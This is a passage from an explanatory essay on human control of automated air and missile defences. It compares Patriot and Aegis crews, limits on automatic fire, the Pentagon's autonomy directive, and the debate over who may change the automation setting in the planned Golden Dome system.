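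### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar automated defences. Both can fire under supervision without a person approving the shot, but the two services run them differently and taught their crews to rely on them to different degrees. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared the two for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The comparison is a rough test of whether training and organisation matter more than the engagement mode.

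By 2002, the Army's official guidance described automatic engagement as Patriot's default, reversing its advice from when it first fielded the system. One reason it gave was the short time available against ballistic missiles. Kahn and colleagues write that the resulting trust in the system was strong enough to affect semi-automatic operation too. They say that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode, but also says that crews accepted the system's identifications too easily.

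The Navy tended to favor human judgment over automation. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

The same manual shows that this scepticism might help little in an emergency. Its rule, when time was short and no correct reply came, was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that distrusted the equipment could therefore still have orders to treat a missing reply as proof. Over Iraq in 2003, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, that rule would have classed the Tornado as an enemy.

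If the Navy's approach were clearly safer, its ships should have made fewer wrong shots than Patriot batteries under similar conditions. Kahn and colleagues give no rates that could show this, and one month after their paper came out, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier. Fair rates would be hard to calculate. A Patriot crew is a few soldiers in a van, while a cruiser has a large combat centre and is often defending itself. The two have also spent different amounts of time in crowded airspace under enemy fire.

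The comparison is more useful for explaining what kind of mistake each crew made. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from the computer, as their training encouraged them to do. The Vincennes's crew reached a wrong conclusion themselves, while their system displayed data that contradicted it. The Gettysburg had the Navy's usual doctrine but little practice with its own group, so a service's reputation for careful human control is weak evidence of how a particular crew will perform.

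Training and organisation also appear among the causes of more of the shootdowns than the mode does. A different mode would clearly have given Lieutenant White a better chance in 2003, but it probably would not have saved the Tornado and might not have changed any of the three cases here. The findings about training are weaker evidence than they look, because investigators examine a unit's training after an accident and can nearly always find something wrong with it. To show that poor training causes wrong shots, they would also have to examine similar units that fired no wrong shots.

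The choice of mode also depends on the organisation. The Army's guidance made automatic mode the default, and its training determined what crews did in that mode. An organisation that trusts a system too much will probably choose the mode with the least supervision and prepare people badly to supervise the system.

Hawley wants Army units to behave more like "high-reliability organizations", which keep working safely in unpredictable conditions because their members stay wary and look for small errors. His examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and flight operations on aircraft carriers. He says Patriot units do not meet that standard. After 2003, the Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications and gave them practice on incidents like the two shootdowns. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers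 still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Training can do only so much if the equipment does not give people what they need. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The group wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The 2003 launcher case partly supports this view, since better software could have kept a battery from firing merely because someone made a launcher ready. But certification before purchase could not have given the Gettysburg's crew more days of practice with their carrier.

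Hawley agrees that design matters, but doubts that anyone can settle it so early. Designers usually need trial and error with a prototype and experienced operators to find out whether people can supervise a system. The Pentagon normally fixes the detailed requirements first and leaves most of the serious evaluation until development is nearly finished. By the time a test shows that crews cannot follow what the machine is doing, the programme rarely has the money or time to redesign it.

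## Modes between manual and automatic, and who may switch them

Engineers can make an inattentive crew less dangerous by limiting what the system may attack by itself. Many settings are possible between having the crew approve every shot and letting the computer fire at anything it labels hostile, and air defences have used several of them for decades. Hawley complained, however, that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-none.

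### Limits on automatic fire

A commander can restrict automatic fire to certain types of threat, speeds, altitudes, sectors of the sky or periods of time. An operator has to decide whether to fire on a track outside those limits.

| Limit | What it protects | How a wrong shot can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type | Aircraft that the software recognises as aircraft | The software labels an aircraft as a missile |
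| Speed | Aircraft, which are much slower than most ballistic missiles | Interference creates a fast false track |
| Altitude | Airliners, if the system fires only well above them | A rocket carrying a satellite climbs through the permitted heights |
| Sector | Traffic on known routes elsewhere | A damaged aircraft strays into the sector |
| Time | Everything that flies after the period ends | Commanders keep extending the period |

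A radar measures speed, height and bearing fairly directly, and the software infers an object's type from those measurements. A limit on speed can therefore catch a labelling error that a limit on threat type would miss. But no limit can correct a bad measurement. The Iranian radar that tracked Flight 752 was misaligned, so a sector limit would have protected the wrong part of the sky.

Limits on automatic fire also weaken the defence against targets outside those limits. An enemy who knows that a battery fires automatically only at fast objects can send slow cruise missiles, which the crew will have to engage manually.

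The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires limits of this kind. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Scharre notes that the 2012 edition mentioned only time, and he reads the 2023 edition as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could still choose a very long period and a very large area.

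### Weapons hold, tight and free

A higher commander also sets one of three weapons-control states for American air defence units. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.

Weapons control states are separate from the engagement mode. A battery can be in semi-automatic mode under weapons free, or in automatic mode under weapons tight.

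Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unknown tracks. Suppose 5% of unknown tracks are hostile. With a friendly jet at risk, the firing threshold in the earlier example was 11%, so the commander should choose weapons tight. If 30% of unknown tracks were hostile, weapons free would be better. With an airliner at risk and a threshold of 93%, he should choose weapons tight in both cases.

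Even under weapons hold, the Patriot crew might have shot down the Tornado in 2003, because that status allows firing in self-defence and the crew thought a missile was heading for their radar.

### Aegis's four settings

The Navy's public fact file describes Aegis as an automated weapons control system, from detection to kill. *Army of None* (2018), for which Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings. In Manual, the crew must engage each track directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the track, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before launch. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the ship fires unless somebody stops it.

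The crew can also tell the computer which tracks each setting applies to, using "doctrine statements", which are rules about properties such as a track's speed, height, range and direction. Aegis and Patriot both rely on fixed if-then rules of this sort, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which contrasts them with machine-learning systems whose rules nobody wrote. Officers can read an if-then rule before a mission and check it against the planned routes of friendly aircraft, which would be much harder with a trained model.

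Scharre found that the Navy treated Auto-Special as a setting for rare emergencies. Aegis ships also have a fire inhibit switch that blocks launches. The switch is a useful safeguard, but it can create the same danger as the launchers on standby did in 2003. If Auto-Special is active and a track already qualifies, releasing the switch may be enough to launch a missile, so whoever releases it needs to know which mode is on.

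### Automatic for missiles, manual for aircraft

The most common compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require an operator's approval to fire at aircraft. Suppose that in one day a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft, two enemy aircraft and ten ballistic missiles, and that interference creates one false track. The software labels 20 of the friendly aircraft as hostile aircraft, and labels one other friendly aircraft and the false track as ballistic missiles. It labels everything else correctly. As in the earlier comparison of modes, the operator approves 10% of the innocent tracks he checks. The numbers are invented, and the decimals are averages over many such days.

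| Mode | Friendly aircraft engaged | False tracks engaged | Real missiles that need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic for everything | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic for ballistic missiles only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a minimum speed | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-automatic for everything | 2.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles prevents 18 of the 21 shots at friendly aircraft without delaying any shot at a real missile. The operator has only 22 aircraft labeled "hostile" to check during the day, and 20 of them are friendly. The label is right 9% of the time, below the 11% threshold, so he should look for other evidence before approving any shot. If he instead approved 31% of the innocent tracks, as the West Point results suggested he might, the battery would engage about seven friendly aircraft.

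In a mode where the operator checks only the tracks that the software sends him, he never gets to check an aircraft that the software has mislabeled as a missile. The batteries involved in the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 were in this kind of mode.

The third row adds a rule that the system may fire automatically only at tracks moving faster than 1,000 metres a second. Iraq's modified Scuds came down at about twice that speed, while fighter jets fly below it. Under this rule, the operator decides whether to fire at the mislabelled aircraft, and he will probably spare it. He would also have to decide about some slower rockets, and he might not have time to approve firing at them.

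The minimum speed doesn't screen out the false track, because the radar's reading of its speed is also wrong. If White's jet was near a false track, as Hawley wrote in 2017, a minimum speed would not have saved him. Requiring a second sensor of a different type to detect the object would have been more useful, since interference that fools a radar is unlikely to produce a matching heat signal.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

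The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A weapon that also has a semi-autonomous mode is not exempt.

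A supervised system such as an air defence can skip the senior review if it attacks objects rather than people and is for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a crewed vehicle, ship or installation. The weapon no longer has to be in the place it defends. Scharre points out that the 2012 edition required people to be located with the weapon, which meant they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

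The 2023 edition added an exemption for systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Scharre notes that this exemption does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. The difference is hard to justify, because less is at stake when nobody is aboard and the conditions for automatic fire should therefore be stricter.

Exempt systems must still pass realistic tests and have trained operators. Their displays must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. A Patriot display that met this requirement in 2003 should have warned the tactical director that a ready launcher would fire.

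One of the 2023 additions addresses a concern similar to Hawley's criticism of reusing Safeguard's logic. If engineers modify an approved weapon so much that its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures fall outside the original approval, it needs a new review by senior officials. But a Patriot battery that defends a base against a missile salvo would probably qualify for the exemption, so those officials might never consider whether the logic suited the mission.

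The exemptions have mattered a great deal in practice. In December 2021, nine years after the first edition, Stumborg and colleagues reported that nobody had put forward a weapon that needed the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and since 2023 any of the officials involved can request a waiver.

### The missing revision

The 2023 edition was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The White House order for an update also requires a yearly review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the order to 5 June, so the 90-day deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by late 2026, so the 2023 rules are the best public guide.

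According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the yearly review should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That could affect who may change a weapon's mode, but the summary is too brief to show how. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update and that he saw more continuity than change. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, called the deadline tight.

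Much of the public argument concerns definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating them. *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can choose targets and direct other weapons to attack them. The proposal is relevant to large networks in which a central computer assigns a target to each interceptor. Such a network already seems to be autonomous under the existing rules, because the computer rather than a person selects the targets. The change would mainly remove an excuse for reviewing only the interceptor.

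Other Pentagon guidance points towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried a Bloomberg report on a targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present, but neither specifies which decisions will count as critical.

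Congress may also set rules. ARI proposes a law requiring that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. The exclusion would cover most of the systems discussed here, and without it the rule would disable some of them. Where the rule did apply, five seconds would be even less time than Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to identify an aircraft.

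A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The reports would be more useful if they also covered mistaken engagements that crews stopped in time, because nobody can currently tell how often supervision works.

### Golden Dome's dial

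Golden Dome, the planned missile defence of the whole United States, will test these rules on a much larger scale. President Trump ordered it in January 2025. It is meant to connect existing systems, including Patriot and Aegis, with new sensors and possibly interceptors in orbit.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in August 2026 that he wants its operators to choose how much of the process is automatic, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). In a speech on 14 September, he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote the speech and support the programme, but consider this part of it badly underexamined.

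The case for speed is strong. The system would have to combine data from military, commercial, civil and allied sensors across a continent, choose an interceptor for each threat, fire it and check whether it had worked. In a large attack, hundreds of missiles might launch at about the same time, each within reach of several interceptors. If people assigned interceptors one by one, they might send two after the same missile and let another through. Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available.

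Slow decisions have also killed people. In January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired at it. Gopalaswamy and Dant also cite the drones that flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Personnel there detected the drones but could not establish their purpose and had no authority to act.

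These cases are stronger evidence for improving decisions than for automatic fire. Langley had plenty of time but lacked authority, which a faster computer would not have supplied. At Tower 22, an automatic mode might have stopped the attack, or it might have shot down the friendly drone.

### The seconds available in the boost phase

Interceptors in orbit would leave people the least time, because their most valuable use is in the boost phase. The American Physical Society estimated in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) that about 16,000 interceptors would be needed in orbit to try to stop ten solid-fuel missiles like North Korea's Hwasong-18 launched in quick succession. So many are needed because the interceptors circle the Earth, and nearly all of them are too far away at any moment.

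As a simplified example, suppose that the missile's motors burn for 180 seconds and that the sensors need 60 seconds to detect it and work out its course. The interceptor must hit the missile at least 30 seconds before the motors stop, because after that the warhead might still reach the United States. That leaves 90 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor that averages 5 kilometres a second can reach 450 kilometres if it launches at once, and each second a person spends deciding reduces that range by 5 kilometres.

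The area one interceptor can cover depends on the square of that distance, so a small delay requires many more interceptors. The last column uses the Society's estimate as the number needed with no delay.

| Time to decide | Interceptor's flight time | Reach | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 s | 450 km | 16,000 |
| 10 s | 80 s | 400 km | about 20,000 |
| 30 s | 60 s | 300 km | 36,000 |
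| 60 s | 30 s | 150 km | 144,000 |

With these figures, ten seconds of human judgement would require about 4,000 more interceptors, and half a minute would more than double the total. The government could in principle buy enough interceptors to give people time to decide, but it would be very expensive. The operator would also have to decide without a reliable impact point.

Guetlein's peacetime setting is still workable, because other interceptors can try to stop the missile later if the operator cannot decide during the boost phase. An intercontinental missile coasts through space for many minutes after that phase. A boost-phase shot matters less when the later defences are good and the attack is small. In a large attack, the later defences may run out of interceptors, which is the best reason for letting the system fire early by itself.

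### What the programme has tested

The first two large tests of Golden Dome focused on its software and on new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June at White Sands in New Mexico. The programme plans bigger tests over the next year if Congress provides the money.

The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. The Space Force's competition among 12 companies has four "gates". The first covers design and component tests, and Guetlein said in August that all the competitors had passed it. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that this gate involved sending data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion, though not every company had to show the same things. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. At the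 last gate, an interceptor must work as part of the whole system.

Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but has not bought "the decision", meaning the rules that connect them. They overstate this a little, since the programme has tested some of the links and has nine companies developing its command network. But a link that delivers data perfectly can still carry an order to fire at a satellite launch. None of the tests that officials have publicly described gave operators a convincing false alarm to see whether they would increase the automation.

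As a remedy, they propose that the government specify the decision software separately and hire a neutral contractor to integrate it. They work in the industry, and this would create work for integration companies, but their questions about authority would need answers no matter who got the contract.

### Who decides that the threat has accelerated

With Guetlein's dial, the most important human decision would become which setting to choose, rather than whether to fire each shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who makes that choice, and how the system should treat a track that might be a launch or debris.

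The authority to switch modes could rest with the president, a senior commander or the crew on duty. In Safeguard, it rested at the top of the chain of command because the interceptors were nuclear, while Patriot was built with the control on the crew's consoles. Guetlein has spoken of giving the choice to "the warfighter", which sounds closer to Patriot. A crew can react quickly, but a president or senior commander is more likely to know whether another country has reason to attack. If the computer could raise its own level of automation, a false alarm from the sensors could also remove the human check on that alarm.

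The evidence is likely to be poor when the decision is most urgent. Suppose the sensors produce one convincing false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a hundred years. An alarm would then be real about one time in eleven. Those odds are reason enough to alert commanders, and might even justify automatic fire at missiles rising from the suspected launch site if a wrong shot would do little harm. They would be weak support for switching every weapon in the network to a more automatic mode.

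Guetlein's stated priorities make the problem harder. He said on 17 September that the programme would first defend against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. In a surprise attack, the system would still be at its peacetime setting when the missiles launched, and some of the people who might have the authority to change it would be among the targets. Raising the setting as a crisis develops suits a war that escalates gradually much better than a surprise attack.

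The government could deal with this by authorising automatic fire in advance for a few narrow cases. For example, it might let the system fire without approval at several missiles that rise together from one country's known launch sites, if two different types of sensor detect them. Gopalaswamy and Dant likewise want the rules written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human involvement.

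Israel's example shows that rules written in advance can work quickly. But a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, whereas a false interception could destroy a rocket with a crew aboard. Israel also tested its rules on thousands of real launches, while Golden Dome's designers will have to rely mostly on simulations.

An adversary might learn which conditions shift the system toward automatic fire. It could then attack with too few missiles to trigger automatic fire, or stage a threatening exercise to trigger it and make the United States waste interceptors. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but it would also leave other countries unsure whether their own test or satellite launch might be shot at.

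A single automation setting would be a bad way to control so many different weapons. Guetlein says that there should be "no seams" between Patriot, Aegis and the other systems. He is right about sharing data, since missing data links contributed to the loss of the Tornado, but each system should keep its own firing rules. An orbital interceptor works far above any airliner, while a Patriot battery near an American city would have airliners in range all day. If a commander raises the level of automation for a missile attack in space, that should not also raise it for a doubtful aircraft track near an airport.

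### Returning to peacetime settings

Commanders have an obvious reason to increase automation in a crisis, but a less clear reason to reduce it. An officer who restores the requirement for human approval an hour before an attack will look negligent, but leaving the system on automatic for another day usually has no consequences for the officer. Patriot batteries in 2003 kept their largely automatic protocol even though they seldom had to fire.

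The length of time in automatic mode can matter more than the decision to enter it. Worldwide, about 300 rockets a year have recently carried satellites into orbit. At that rate, if a false alarm puts the system in automatic mode for one hour, there is about a 3% chance that a rocket will launch in that time. If the system stays in automatic mode for 30 days, it will have to recognise about 25 launches correctly. Other countries would announce most of them in advance, but Norway had announced the research rocket that still alarmed Russian radar crews in 1995.

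One remedy is to make automatic mode expire after a fixed time unless an authorised officer renews it. If the officer forgets, the system goes back to requiring human approval. This suits a Patriot battery in a conventional war, because the crew can easily renew the mode every hour. It suits a nuclear attack less well, because the first warheads could cut communications or kill the officers who can renew the mode. Once the mode expired, the defence would need approvals that nobody could give.

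The designers could extend the period automatically if the sensors had detected nuclear explosions, the kind of evidence that Perimeter reportedly required. They could also give several commanders in different places the authority to renew the mode. Both measures would keep the defence working during a real attack, but would also make a mistaken automatic setting harder to cancel. A single officer should therefore be able to reduce the automation, even if increasing it requires two people. But a mistaken or disloyal officer could then weaken the defence during an attack, so the rule is safest where later interceptors can still stop a missile that the first ones miss.
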